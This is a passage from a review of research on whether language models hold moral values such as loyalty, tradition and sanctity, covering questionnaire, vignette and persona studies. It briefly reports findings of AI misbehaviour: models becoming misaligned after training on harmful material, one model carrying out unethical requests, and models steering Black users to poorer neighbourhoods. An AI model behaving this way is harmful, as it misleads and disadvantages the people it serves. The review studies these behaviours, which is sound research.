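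Models also exaggerate the differences between parties, though by less. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, asked six models to predict how Republicans and Democrats would answer a moral foundations questionnaire, and compared the predictions with 919 people's answers. They modelled the exaggeration as

predicted Republican score = (1 + γ) × *R* − γ × *D*

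where *R* and *D* are the real averages for Republicans and Democrats. If Republicans average 4 on loyalty and Democrats 3, an accurate model has a γ of 0 and predicts 4. GPT-4's average γ was 0.60, which would give a prediction of 1.6 × 4 − 0.6 × 3 = 4.6. Most of the models overstated Republicans' concern with loyalty and authority but hardly distorted sanctity, where the characters of Smith-Vaniz and colleagues had gone so far wrong. Which value a model exaggerates evidently depends on how one describes the person.

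People exaggerate in the same way. On policy questions, for which Jeoung and colleagues also had human predictions, people's γ was 0.44 and the models' ranged from 0.59 to 1.66. Prompting can reduce the exaggeration in models. When the researchers explained the bias to GPT-4 and asked it to revise its answers to the moral questionnaire, a measure of stereotyping fell from 157 to 18, slightly below the 23 they calculated from the real answers.

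Persona prompting therefore usually moves a model in the right direction. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) found the same shift towards the binding foundations for conservative personas in GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3. The size of the shift is much less reliable, and adding biographical detail to a political label, such as a home state or occupation, can make the portrayal less accurate.

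The answers without a persona are harder to reconcile with Kirgis's results. On the questionnaire, the models agreed with statements about loyalty, authority and sanctity more than conservatives did, but on the vignettes, Kirgis's models judged breaches of these values too mildly. A general tendency to agree would explain part of this difference. It would also make a model look conservative, because American conservatives weight the five foundations about equally, and a model that agreed with every statement would appear to do the same. DaVinci2, whose default answers were closest to those of conservatives, also gave the foundations fairly similar scores. A tendency to agree is less of a problem for the vignettes, since the models' ratings were too high for some foundations and too low for others.

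### Three explanations and what they predict

The low weights on the vignettes could have come from the training text. Oliver and colleagues note that web text is disproportionately secular and Western, and a model trained on it might adopt its writers' priorities. When the researchers asked their six models to describe themselves after each round, 24 of the 30 answers about religion were "secular humanist" and 21 of the 30 about politics were "progressive".

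Post-training is another possible source. The people who rate a model's replies follow guidelines that emphasise avoiding harm and being fair, and Oliver and colleagues add that most of these raters have similar backgrounds. If raters consistently reward concern for a victim and never reward concern for a regiment or a parish, the model learns to give loyalty less weight, even if no guideline mentions it.

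A deeper explanation, based on the argument from missing experience, is that a model that feels no disgust and belongs to no people has no reason to mind when someone defiles a corpse or mocks a country. The three explanations lead to different predictions.

| Source of the low weights | Base models | Conservative personas | Larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | Low weights from the start | Weights rise to match what the text says about conservatives, clichés included | Weights settle at the average of the text |
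| Post-training and its raters | Weights close to people's, which fall during post-training | Weights rise, because the model still knows the values | Weights fall further if developers train these models more heavily |
| Missing experience | Low weights from the start | Portraits stay shallow, above all for sanctity and loyalty | The gap persists, or narrows if more text can compensate |

The most direct test of base models would be to give the vignettes to a base model and to the assistant made from it. Kirgis tested only finished assistants. Abdulhai and colleagues come closest, comparing DaVinci2 with its successor DaVinci3, which they believe had additional training on human feedback. They conclude that this training moved the model away from people, but their figures suggest that the effect differed between groups. DaVinci3 was closer than DaVinci2 to five of the nine human groups in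 their comparison, including all three Korean groups and American liberal students. It was further from two groups of conservatives and one group of online volunteers with moderate views.

That pattern fits the second explanation, in which post-training makes models resemble conservatives less. But the evidence is weak, because DaVinci2 had already undergone some post-training and the two models may differ in other ways. DaVinci2's resemblance to conservatives may also have come from giving all the foundations similar scores.

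Later training can change these scores. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that models tended to shift towards the opposite pole of a moral foundation when developers' usual training was followed by training on harmful material, and shifted back after corrective training. The shifts were clear when the material was trivia and weaker when it was computer code. Post-training also changes the internal directions for the foundations, and Yu and colleagues found that these changes differ by model family.

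Differences between companies' models are the best available evidence that post-training plays a role. The gap between individualizing and binding breaches was almost twice as large for Claude as for Grok. No model has lived experience, so its absence can't explain why some models are much closer to people than others. The companies' training texts also differ, but probably less than their ideas of a good assistant.

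The Decoder's *Same prompt different morals* describes a 2026 comparison in which Claude Opus 4.7 carried out only 24% of requests that would have broken a moral principle, while Grok 4.2 carried out ethically charged requests that other models refused. Claude differed most from the other models on honesty, and Anthropic's published constitution for Claude sets standards of honesty well above ordinary human ones. Kirgis suspects that training that rewards honesty lowers the weight models give to loyalty wherever the two conflict.

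The persona results count against the simplest version of the missing-experience explanation, in which models understand these values too poorly to weigh them heavily. A model that gives sanctity too little weight by default can give it too much when asked to answer as a conservative persona, such as a hardware-store owner. This exaggeration could still result from missing experience, since someone who knew conservatives only from reading about them would also get them wrong. But people with lived experience exaggerate the other party's views too. Seeing a group from outside may be enough to cause the exaggeration, and much of the text about conservatives describes them from outside.

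Missing experience also doesn't easily explain how the weights change with capability. No model has any experience, so a more capable one should do no worse than a less capable one, but Kirgis found that the gap grew with capability. The training text doesn't easily explain this growth either, unless the text itself changed. Among the early models that Abdulhai and colleagues tested, DaVinci2 was closer to people on most comparisons than the smaller models were, which suggests that size at first made models better at answering a questionnaire at all. Since then, capability and post-training have increased together, and Kirgis's comparison can't separate their effects.

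Reasoning might also contribute to the growing gap. Oliver and colleagues cite research which found that abstract thinking strengthens people's individualizing foundations, while thinking about concrete situations strengthens the binding ones. A model trained to reason from principles might give less weight to loyalty for the same reason that a person thinking abstractly would.

The models' ratings for care are also hard to explain if models judge some wrongs too mildly because they lack the relevant feelings. On this view, a model without experience should lack compassion as well as disgust, so it should underrate cruelty as well as defilement. But Kirgis's models judged breaches of care more severely than Americans did. A defender of this view would have to explain why text can replace compassion but not disgust or attachment to a group. One possible reason is that people write about suffering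 at length and often say why it matters, whereas they rarely explain what is wrong with eating pizza off a corpse.

### People who also give these values little weight

Americans who call themselves liberal give the binding foundations (loyalty, authority and sanctity) less weight than conservatives do, although they too have bodies, families and a country. A whole population can also give these foundations less weight than care and fairness. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) uses a survey of 1,282 Norwegians, with highly educated people slightly overrepresented, in which loyalty, authority and sanctity each scored 5 to 7 points below care and fairness on a scale from 6 to 36. These scores are not a reason to think Norwegians lack the experience needed to understand loyalty.

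A low weight alone is therefore poor evidence of missing experience. Most of what Kirgis found could describe a group of educated, secular liberals, and the models' descriptions of themselves also fit such a group. Missing experience would explain something that politics doesn't only if the models gave these values less weight than any sizeable group of people does.

Kirgis compared his models with the average American, so his results can't show whether the models weigh these values differently from American liberals. To find out, he would need to compare them with only the liberals in the survey. A difference seems most likely for loyalty, which had the largest gap. If the models judged the employee who jokes with competitors about his company's bad year more mildly than even American liberals do, a liberal outlook would not be enough to explain it. Training for honesty and the lack of any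 group to be loyal to would then both be plausible causes. Testing models with different amounts of honesty training could help separate them.

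## Tradition and conformity in Schwartz's system of values

Schwartz's system, unlike moral foundations theory, defines each value partly by the other values it conflicts with, which allows a further test of models. People who put more weight on tradition tend to put more on conformity and security, and less on self-direction and stimulation. If a model represents tradition as people do, its answers should show the same pattern.

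The trade-off between conflicting values concerns differences between respondents, so averages can't show it. On average, people rank both tradition and stimulation in the lower half of their priorities, even though the two conflict.

### How researchers score the questionnaire

The current portrait questionnaire has 57 short portraits, three for each of the 19 refined values. Respondents rate each portrait from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). Some people mark nearly everything 5 and others hardly go above 3, so researchers subtract each respondent's own average. If *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ are the ratings of the three portraits for a value and *m* is the respondent's average over all 57, the centred score is

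*c* = (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃)/3 − *m*

Suppose one chatbot rates the three tradition portraits 4, 5 and 3, and its average over the whole questionnaire is 4.8. Another rates them 3, 4 and 2, with an overall average of 2.6. The raw tradition scores are 4.0 and 3.0, which makes the first chatbot look more traditional. Subtracting each chatbot's overall average gives centred scores of −0.8 and +0.4, which means the first rates tradition below its own average and the second rates it above. Schwartz's theory is about the priority of each value relative to the others, so the centred scores are the right ones to compare.

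Real chatbots differ in this way too. When Segerer gave an older 40-item version to ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, ChatGPT gave the highest ratings to all four broad groups of values, and DeepSeek gave the lowest to most of them. Taken at face value, these ratings would make ChatGPT both the most conservative of the three and the most open to change.

Centring makes the 19 scores add up to zero, so if one rises, others have to fall. If all 19 vary equally, this alone makes the average correlation between them −1/18, or about −0.06. This correlation is far too weak to produce the circle, and it doesn't explain why tradition should conflict with stimulation in particular.

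### Which prompts produce the circle

In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) gave the 57 portraits to GPT-4, Gemini Pro, two Llama 3.1 models and two Gemma 2 models, all now several generations old. They used five kinds of prompt and ran each 300 times per model, then repeated everything with a different randomness setting. They compared the models' answers with those of 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups.

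The researchers then drew a map of the 19 values for each model and prompt, placing values close together if their scores rose and fell together across the 300 runs. The human answers form a rough circle in the order the theory predicts. The researchers rotated and shifted each model's map to best fit the human one, then added up the squared distances that remained, so a total of 0 would be a perfect match.

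| Prompt | Whom the model had to answer as | Remaining distance |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Nobody in particular | 0.42 to 0.92 |
| Demographic | Someone of a given age, gender, occupation and hobby | 0.15 to 0.75 |
| Name | Someone with a given title and surname | 0.12 to 0.71 |
| Generated persona | A character the model had just invented | 0.22 to 0.58 |
| Value anchor | Someone who holds one given value | 0.10 to 0.23 |

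With the basic prompt, the models either gave almost the same answers every time or rated portraits of the same value inconsistently. Rozen and colleagues conclude that one can't treat a model as an individual with coherent priorities. Only the inconsistent ratings support this. A person who filled in the questionnaire 300 times in one afternoon wouldn't produce Schwartz's circle of values either, because the circle emerges only from differences between people.

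The value anchor came closest to the human map, or tied for closest, in all but one setting. Its wording comes from another questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory. For tradition, the model was prompted to answer as a person who is "following cultural family or religious practices". A high tradition score is unsurprising with this prompt, but the prompt mentions none of the other 18 values, and the models' scores for those were much as the theory predicts. Averaged over all the anchors, scores were high for values next to the anchored one and fell to a low on the opposite side of the circle, roughly along a sine curve. Only the smaller Gemma model departed from this pattern.

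Rozen and colleagues wondered where the models had learned the relations between values that Schwartz's theory predicts. Earlier researchers had searched newspapers and social media for words associated with each value and hadn't necessarily found those relations. A newspaper often reports both sides of a dilemma, whereas a person who holds two conflicting values feels the strain and may give one of them up.

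### Where tradition, conformity and security rank

The same runs also show the average priority given to each value. The table gives ranks out of 19 for the value-anchor prompt with randomness switched off. The refined theory splits conformity into obeying rules and not upsetting other people, and splits security into personal safety and the safety of society.

| Value | People | GPT-4 | Gemini Pro | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Gemma 9B | Gemma 27B |
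|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Conformity (rules) | 16 | 12 | 15 | 10 | 12 | 7 | 7 |
| Conformity (people) | 14 | 15 | 13 | 12 | 15 | 12 | 14 |
| Security (society) | 7 | 8 | 12 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Security (personal) | 8 | 9 | 14 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 11 |

Tradition has the same low rank for the models as for people, with only the two kinds of power below it, so its low rank in the models is not a sign of missing lived experience. The models' averages cover personas with very different values, but the choice of personas doesn't seem to explain the result, because tradition still ranked between 14th and 18th when the prompt gave only a name.

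The models differ more from people in the size of their scores. People's centred score for tradition was −0.72, and five of the six models scored lower, down to −1.57 for Gemini Pro. In nearly every case, the models also rated both kinds of power further below average than people did, so they may simply spread their ratings more widely.

Obeying rules ranked higher in every model than in people, which would fit the suggestion by Yu and colleagues that training rewards compliance.

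Segerer reports tradition, conformity and security only as one group, conservation. The three chatbots rated conservation about the same as openness to change (an estimated difference of −0.002, with a plausible range of about 0.44 either way). This result is more reliable than a comparison of raw scores between chatbots, because the statistical model adjusted for each chatbot's general tendency to agree. But a chatbot could have an average score for conservation and still rank the values within it as far apart as people do. In the human data that Rozen and colleagues used, the safety of society ranks 7th and tradition 17th.

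*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of this kind and the hardest to interpret. It compares the answers of 106 models to 242 questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, with those of about 95,000 people. Each model answered under 625 sets of circumstances, which varied in economic pressure, social norms, risk and rank. Stimulation ranked first for most of the commercial models. Among the models whose leading values the paper lists, none had tradition or security in its top three, and only Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 had conformity there, in third place.

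The World Values Survey wasn't designed to measure Schwartz's ten values in this way, so Zhang and colleagues had five language models vote on which values each question reflects. All five assigned a question about the importance of friends to stimulation and conformity, although benevolence seems the obvious choice. The human scores are also strange, because power ranks second and conformity third, whereas power ranks last in the data Rozen and colleagues used. Zhang and colleagues also didn't centre the scores, so a value can rank high merely because people readily agree with the questions assigned to it. Their ranking is therefore poor evidence of where models place tradition.

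They also tried to shift each value in two small models, which is a fairer comparison because it uses the same questions before and after. For most values, changing the prompt was enough. Tradition was among the most resistant. In Llama 3.2 3B, it passed the researchers' threshold only after further training, and in Qwen2.5 7B it didn't pass even then. Prompting was enough to shift conformity in both models and security in Qwen. Security also shifted in Llama when the prompted model reasoned step by step. Tradition may be unusually fixed in these models, or the questions assigned to it may have too little in common to move together.

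Across a larger group of models, step-by-step reasoning produced a slight shift towards conservation and self-enhancement, with no value moving by more than 0.056 on a scale from 0 to 1. Kirgis had expected reasoning to make models less strict about loyalty and authority, which would suggest a shift in the opposite direction.

### Sorting statements under forced choice

Another way to deal with respondents who agree with everything is to limit how many statements they can rate highly. Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, asked 35 people to sort 140 moral statements into nine columns, from −4 (extremely unacceptable) to +4 (extremely important). Each column had a fixed number of places, so everyone's placements averaged zero. Twelve models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, ranked the same statements from first to last, and the researchers divided each ranking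 into the same nine columns.

The people's answers fell into three viewpoints, held by 22, 8 and 5 people. The placements for each viewpoint give the following averages.

| Value | Viewpoint of 22 people | Viewpoint of 8 people | Viewpoint of 5 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition (10 statements) | 0.9 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Conformity (10 statements) | 1.4 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Security (13 statements) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

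Security was the only one of the three values that every group placed above the middle. Conformity's lead in the largest group is partly due to how the statements were labelled. Two of the conformity statements that this group put in the top column were that respecting someone includes respecting their right to say no, and that children should learn to respect elders "but also to question injustice". Someone who cares mainly about self-direction could endorse both.

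Zheng and colleagues report how closely the models' arrangement of the statements matched the human one, but not where the models placed each value. The match was weak. The models scored between 0.04 and 0.37 on one measure, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and between −0.04 and 0.18 on another. Newer models did no better than older ones. In a simpler comparison, the median correlation between a model's average ranking and the human viewpoint it most resembled was 0.14.

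Several features of the study weaken this result as evidence against the models. The human arrangement reflects differences between people's viewpoints, while each model's arrangement reflects differences between ten runs of the same model, which may be little more than noise. Two Qwen models each gave the same ranking in every run, so the researchers couldn't calculate a match for them. Asking a model to rank 140 statements at once also seems unreliable. When the researchers reworded the instructions for GPT-5.1, its average rankings under the two wordings correlated at only 0.10 with randomness switched off and 0.30 with it on.

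Some of the human placements are puzzling too. The largest group chose the "extremely unacceptable" column for the statement that a society with widespread homelessness and hunger is failing morally. Perhaps they meant that homelessness was unacceptable, not the statement about it.

Forced choice would be a good way to test whether tradition is rejected in favor of its opposites, self-direction and stimulation. But this set has 13 statements about self-direction and none about stimulation, so it can test only the first.

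### How much of the circle is in the wording

In *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025) found much of Schwartz's structure without asking a model to rate anything. They used a model to turn each of the 57 portraits into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and then checked which portraits resembled each other.

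At first no opposites appeared, because the portraits are all similar: each is a short sentence about what is important to somebody. The researchers then averaged the 57 lists of numbers and subtracted this average from each one. They suggest treating each position in the list as a respondent who has "rated" all the portraits. The subtraction is then the same as centring, which removes each respondent's own average. Afterwards the values formed a rough circle, with conformity opposite self-direction.

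In the best of the five embedding models, the three portraits for each value varied together about as consistently as they do in human answers. Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of this consistency, is 1 when the portraits always vary together, and it was about zero for random numbers. It averaged 0.77 for the embeddings and 0.70 for people. For tradition it was 0.83 for the embeddings and 0.80 for people, and for obeying rules it was 0.90 and 0.81.

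The relations between values matched less closely. Across all 171 pairs of values, the correlations from the embeddings explained 55% of the variation in the human correlations.

The questionnaire and the theory behind it are available online, so the models may have learned from their training text which portraits belong together. Pellert and colleagues doubt that this matters much, since they never told the models what they were trying to reconstruct, but a model that had read about the questionnaire wouldn't need to be told. New portraits that have never been online would be a better test.

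The structure offers a simple explanation of the value-anchor results, whether it comes from the meaning of the sentences or from memory. A model told to answer as someone who follows religious practices could give high ratings to portraits close in meaning to the instruction and low ratings to those far from it. It would then produce the circle without having any priorities of its own. Reproducing the circle is therefore weak evidence that a model holds tradition as a value, but decent evidence that it has learned which aims go together and which conflict. That knowledge probably got into the language because people wrote about how hard it was to please their parents and also go their own way.

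The wording of the questionnaire may also affect people's answers, but there is other evidence that people's values fit Schwartz's circle, such as the attitudes of 35,000 Europeans towards gay people. The closest equivalent for models is an experiment by Yu and colleagues. They found that steering models from authority towards care usually lowered tradition and conformity, but they too used a version of Schwartz's questionnaire to measure the effect.

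A sharper test would focus on the 45% of the variation that the embeddings don't account for. Some of it is probably noise in people's answers, but some may reflect how values combine in people's lives. For example, stimulation is closer to hedonism in the embeddings than in people's answers. If a model playing many different characters put stimulation where people put it, the wording of the portraits alone wouldn't explain the match.

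## When a questionnaire answer shows that a model holds a value

If a model can reproduce Schwartz's circle from the wording of the portraits, its scores may reflect little more than how it answers questionnaires. The same doubt applies to its scores for loyalty and sanctity. Whether the doubt is justified depends on what it means to hold a value.

A model can state a value, have a stable disposition to apply it, or endorse it, all without feeling anything. It *states* loyalty as a value when it agrees that people should stand by relatives who have done wrong. It has a *stable disposition* to apply the value if it gives the family bond some weight whenever users ask what to do about a brother who shoplifts, however they phrase the question. It *endorses* the value if it also treats loyalty as a good reason, so that it cites the bond because the bond decided its answer, and doesn't drop the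 value when a user offers a bad argument against it.

In people too, stating a value, acting on it and wanting to act on it don't always go together. A candidate for office may state a love of country that he never acts on, and a woman who always covers for her brother may wish she didn't. A questionnaire records only what somebody states, so researchers need further checks before using it as evidence of anything more.

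### What psychologists require of a test

Psychologists check a new test in several ways before they trust its scores. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) applied three of these checks to language models.

- *Reliability* means that the result stays the same when only irrelevant details change. A model that agrees that chastity is a virtue when "strongly agree" is the last option should still agree when it is the first.
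- *Convergent validity* means that the scores go together with scores on related tests, as theory predicts. Models that agree more with statements about loyalty should also be harsher on the employee who jokes with competitors about his company's bad year.
- *Ecological validity* means that the scores predict behaviour in ordinary use. If a user asks whether to turn a disused chapel into a nightclub, a model with a high sanctity score should be more likely to mention that the place was holy.

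Reliability alone isn't enough. A model that marked the middle option every time would be perfectly reliable, and its scores would be worthless.

### Seventeen models and the advice they gave

Jung and colleagues gave 17 models established tests of sexism, racism and morality. The moral test was the older, 30-item Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Most of the 17 were open models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. The strongest was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is now well behind the best models.

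When the questions were reworded, most models were about as consistent between the two versions as 144 Americans who took both. Reversing the order of the answer options had a larger effect. On the moral questionnaire, the share of answers that stayed the same after the reversal ranged from 40% for Llama 3.1 8B to 72% for Llama 3.1 70B. These figures overstate the effect of order, because even a shift from 4 to 5 counts as a change and models' answers vary from run to run anyway. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 62% of its answers after the reversal, but it kept only 67% when the researchers replaced a colon with a question mark.

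Other moral tests have similar problems. *Large Language Model Psychometrics*, a 2025 review by Ye, Jin and colleagues, reports that models' high scores on a test of moral reasoning fall substantially when researchers change the language or the prompt.

The check on convergent validity went better. As with people, models that scored higher on authority also tended to score higher on "benevolent" sexism, the view that women are pure and need men's protection. The correlation was 0.43, but this evidence is borderline and comes from only 17 models, several of which are versions of one another. None of the predicted links involved loyalty or sanctity.

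To check the questionnaire's ecological validity, Jung and colleagues asked the models for advice on 227 everyday dilemmas, each linked to one moral foundation. One model couldn't follow the instructions, which left 16 models. GPT-4o judged whether the advice favoured the action that fits the foundation, and agreed with human judges in 88 of 100 sampled cases. If the questionnaire were ecologically valid, models with higher sanctity scores, for example, would have given more advice in favour of sanctity. But for all five foundations, the correlation between score and advice was negative or only weakly positive.

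The results for racism and sexism were worse. Models with lower racism scores tended to show more bias when they recommended neighbourhoods, sending Black users to poorer areas than white users. Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt statement about race triggers a model's safety training, but a request for housing advice does not. Differences in knowledge may also explain part of this, since a model has to know which neighbourhoods are poor before it can steer anyone towards them. The smallest Gemma model showed almost no bias in this task.

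The table shows how often the advice favoured each foundation.

| Foundation | Dilemmas | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 60 | 23% | 34% |
| Loyalty | 43 | 32% | 46% |
| Sanctity | 44 | 39% | 57% |
| Care | 37 | 44% | 64% |
| Fairness | 43 | 59% | 71% |

On sanctity, 14 of the 16 models were between 49% and 57%, and repeated runs of a single model typically varied by two to five points. The models gave such similar advice that even a good questionnaire would have had few differences to predict.

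The dilemmas may also be partly to blame. In one sanctity dilemma, a family friend refuses to shower, and telling her that she smells counts as the choice in favour of sanctity. This has little to do with chastity or what God would approve of, which the questionnaire asks about. In a loyalty dilemma, reporting an underperforming colleague to the manager counts as loyal, although many people would say the loyal choice was to keep quiet. The study therefore gives good reason not to predict a model's advice from its questionnaire score, but it is weaker evidence that the models have no stable dispositions.

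The averages resemble the vignette results, in which models gave loyalty and authority less weight than care and fairness. The resemblance may be accidental, because nobody matched the dilemmas for difficulty or asked people to answer them.

### Principles and cases in earlier models

Nunes, Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?*, compared GPT-4's and Claude 2.1's answers about abstract principles on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire with their verdicts on concrete cases in the Moral Foundations Vignettes. Within each instrument, the models' answers were about as consistent as people's. But the abstract answers explained only 1% to 10% of the variation in the models' verdicts, compared with 17% to 38% for people, according to *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview by MINT Lab, a philosophy group at the Australian National University.

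This looks like hypocrisy, but the method may have produced part of the gap. With only two models, the variation must have come from running each model many times. Abdurahman, Atari and colleagues (2024), in *Perils and opportunities in using large language models in psychological research*, explain why such runs are a poor substitute for a sample of people. A model gives each possible answer *i* an internal score *z*ᵢ and picks it with probability

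*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σₖ exp(*z*ₖ/*T*)

where *T*, the temperature, is a setting that controls how random the choice is. Suppose that for a statement about loyalty the answer "4" scores 5, the answers "3" and "5" score 2 each, and the rest are negligible. At a temperature of 1, the model answers "4" about 91% of the time, and the variance of its answers is about 0.09. Among people who range from indifferent to fiercely loyal, the variance might easily be ten times as large. The model's variance reflects only how sure it is of its answer.

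Abdurahman and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer the MFQ-2 questionnaire 1,000 times and compared its answers with those of 3,902 people from 19 populations. The variance in the model's answers was 43 to 121 times smaller than in people's, depending on the foundation. The foundations also related to each other differently than in the human data. They rightly conclude that such a model can't stand in for a diverse group of people.

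A narrow spread of answers isn't evidence that the model lacks a value, since someone with firm views on loyalty would also give much the same answer 1,000 times. But it makes the figures that MINT Lab cites hard to interpret. If a model's agreement with loyalty in principle hardly varies between runs, that agreement can't explain much of the variation in its verdicts, even if the two are consistent.

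Later models score high on the binding foundations in questionnaires but give mild ratings to vignettes about them, which also suggests a mismatch. This evidence doesn't depend on comparing repeated runs, though the scores and ratings come from separate studies.

### Questions from real conversations

In *Value Portrait*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) tried to make the test more like ordinary use. They collected 104 real questions from chatbot conversations, Reddit and the advice column Dear Abby, and had GPT-4o write five replies to each. About 46 people rated each reply for how similar it was to their own thoughts and also filled in one of Schwartz's questionnaires. A reply became a test item for tradition only if people who valued tradition more tended to rate the reply as more similar to their own thoughts.

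Most earlier collections instead rely on human or machine readers to label each text with the value it expresses. When Han and colleagues used their own method to check samples from two of these collections, only 5% of the items in one and 10% in the other matched the labels. This suggests that a sentence can sound traditional to an outsider without appealing to people who care about tradition.

Across 44 models, benevolence, security and self-direction scored highest. Tradition scored low, as it does among people, and so did power and achievement.

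Some of the items Han and colleagues selected may have nothing to do with the value they are supposed to measure. The study tested 520 replies against ten values, and 549 of the 5,200 correlations passed the threshold. With 46 raters per reply, chance alone would produce about 220. A more important weakness is that the models only rated how similar each reply was to their "own thoughts". Although the material is realistic, these ratings are still self-reports, and they might not match the advice a model would write if the same user asked it directly.

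### Verdicts that change with the mood of the text

A stable disposition should also stay the same when irrelevant text accompanies the question. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed short stories unrelated to the case before moral questions. A pleasant story might describe a picnic, and an unpleasant one a foul smell. They tested GPT-4.1 and three small models with 3 or 4 billion parameters.

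In clear-cut cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant stories lowered Llama 3.2 3B's probability of choosing the right action by more than 30% on average. But neutral and pleasant stories lowered it too, so much of the drop came from adding any story. The largest effect of unpleasant stories compared with neutral ones was roughly 10%. Unpleasant stories also made the small models judge other people's everyday behaviour more harshly, but did not significantly change GPT-4.1's judgements of others.

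Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help, and letting them reason first only reduced the effect. One model's reasoning suggests a cause. After a story about a dirty flat, it considered that the user might be in a bad mood and what such a person would be likely to do, so it was predicting behaviour instead of deciding what was right. A questionnaire score could likewise be a prediction of what a respectable person would tick.

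### Whether people do any better

People are inconsistent too, and hardly anyone would hold a value if that required perfect consistency. Even in the human data that MINT Lab cites, abstract principles explained less than 40% of the variation in verdicts. Shaw and colleagues mention experiments in which shoppers were more helpful when they could smell cinnamon rolls and people were less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. Other experiments linked disgusting smells to disapproval of gay marriage. Critics dispute some of this research.

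This is a good reply to anyone who infers from a few contradictions that a model has no values. It works less well for contradictions that people seldom show. Somebody who values loyalty may betray a friend out of fear and then feel guilty or make excuses, which shows that loyalty still matters to her. There is no similar explanation for an answer that changes because the options are in reverse order, and earlier research found that reversing them has little effect on people.

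To judge the reply properly, researchers would need the same people to fill in the questionnaire, rate the vignettes and write advice on the dilemmas the models were given. Some should repeat the tasks a few weeks later, with the options reversed or an irrelevant story added, so that researchers could separate ordinary noise from real inconsistency. The sample should also include many people who care a lot about loyalty and sanctity. Jung and colleagues' 144 participants answered only the questionnaires, so their study can't show whether people's moral scores would have predicted their advice on these dilemmas any better.

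*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* comes closer to this design. The researchers gave 22 realistic dilemmas to several models and to 285 people from a representative American sample. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, they tested whether the wording of a question changed the answers. As the title indicates, the models showed human biases more strongly than people did. The dilemmas set self-interest against the common good or involved weighing costs and benefits, so a similar study of loyalty and sanctity is still needed.

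### Testing more than the verdict

Agreement with people's verdicts may be the wrong target in any case. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers that test models' moral competence. In 52 of them, researchers compared the models' judgements with a reference such as the answers of online workers. Snoswell and colleagues object that reasonable people disagree about most hard moral questions, so there is often no correct answer to compare with. They would rather ask whether a model is reasonable, which for them means four things:

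- its verdicts stay within an acceptable range
- it can justify them with adequate reasons
- it treats morally similar cases alike
- its mistakes are understandable ones

The reasons also have to be the ones that actually led to the verdict, which none of the 69 papers investigated.

They also want to test whether a model notices a moral issue that nobody has pointed out. Nearly all existing tests present cases in which every detail matters. Suppose a user pastes in a long list of things to sell from his late grandmother's flat, and between the toaster and the lamps is an urn with his grandfather's ashes. A model with a working sense of sanctity should flag the urn. MINT Lab describes a 2025 experiment by Kilov and colleagues in which models generally did better than people without special training on standard cases, but several did significantly worse than people when the researchers buried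 the relevant facts among irrelevant ones.

The proposal suits sanctity and loyalty, since whole societies disagree about them. But somebody still has to decide which verdicts are acceptable, and with sanctity that is often what people disagree about. A secular panel might call it unreasonable to forbid an act that harms nobody, and would then fail a model for giving sanctity real weight.

### When a score means more than a way of answering

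A high or low score for loyalty, authority or sanctity is good evidence of a stable disposition if it meets the following conditions. None of these studies checked all the conditions in the same model.

- The score survives reversed options, new wording and irrelevant context. It also survives subtracting the model's average rating.
- The value influences tasks that never mention it, such as advice about the urn. A model that condemns an act and then helps with it fails this condition.
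- The score and the behaviour change together. Researchers could steer one model towards sanctity in several steps, as Yu and colleagues did, and check whether its advice on chapels and ashes shifts along with its score while its advice on tax returns stays the same. This would avoid having to compare models that all give similar advice.
- The value sometimes wins when it conflicts with another. MINT Lab cites a study of 20 models that chose truth over loyalty in 93% of dilemmas. If loyalty nearly always loses, agreeing that loyalty matters means little.

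Evidence that a model endorses a value would have to come from the reasons it gives. If a model advises against selling an urn and gives the family's mourning as the reason, researchers could change the story so that the family has asked for the urn to be sold. If the model then gave the same advice with a new reason, its original reason would have had little to do with its advice.

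## Sanctity without disgust

A person can object to selling an urn of ashes without feeling sick. Ashes are dry and clean, and the sale would cause nobody pain. Yet most research on sanctity is about disgust, and much of the doubt that models can represent sanctity comes from their having no body that can feel nausea. Whether that matters depends on what sanctity is and how much disgust drives people's judgements.

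### What counts as a breach of sanctity

The word "sanctity" covers bodily disgust, degradation and holiness, which often occur together but can come apart.

Bodily disgust is revulsion at things like faeces, rotten meat and corpses. It is hard to argue away, and people balk at chocolate shaped like dog faeces even though they know it is chocolate. But disgust alone is not a moral judgement, since a nurse emptying a bedpan may feel strong disgust without thinking anyone has done wrong.

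Degradation means treating a person or a body as something lower than it is. The morgue employee who eats his pizza off a corpse degrades it even if the corpse is clean. Holiness belongs to whatever a community or a god has set apart from ordinary use, such as a shrine, a scroll or a fast day. Someone who writes a shopping list on a page of scripture violates its holiness even if their hands are clean, and believers who saw it would probably feel outrage or dread rather than nausea.

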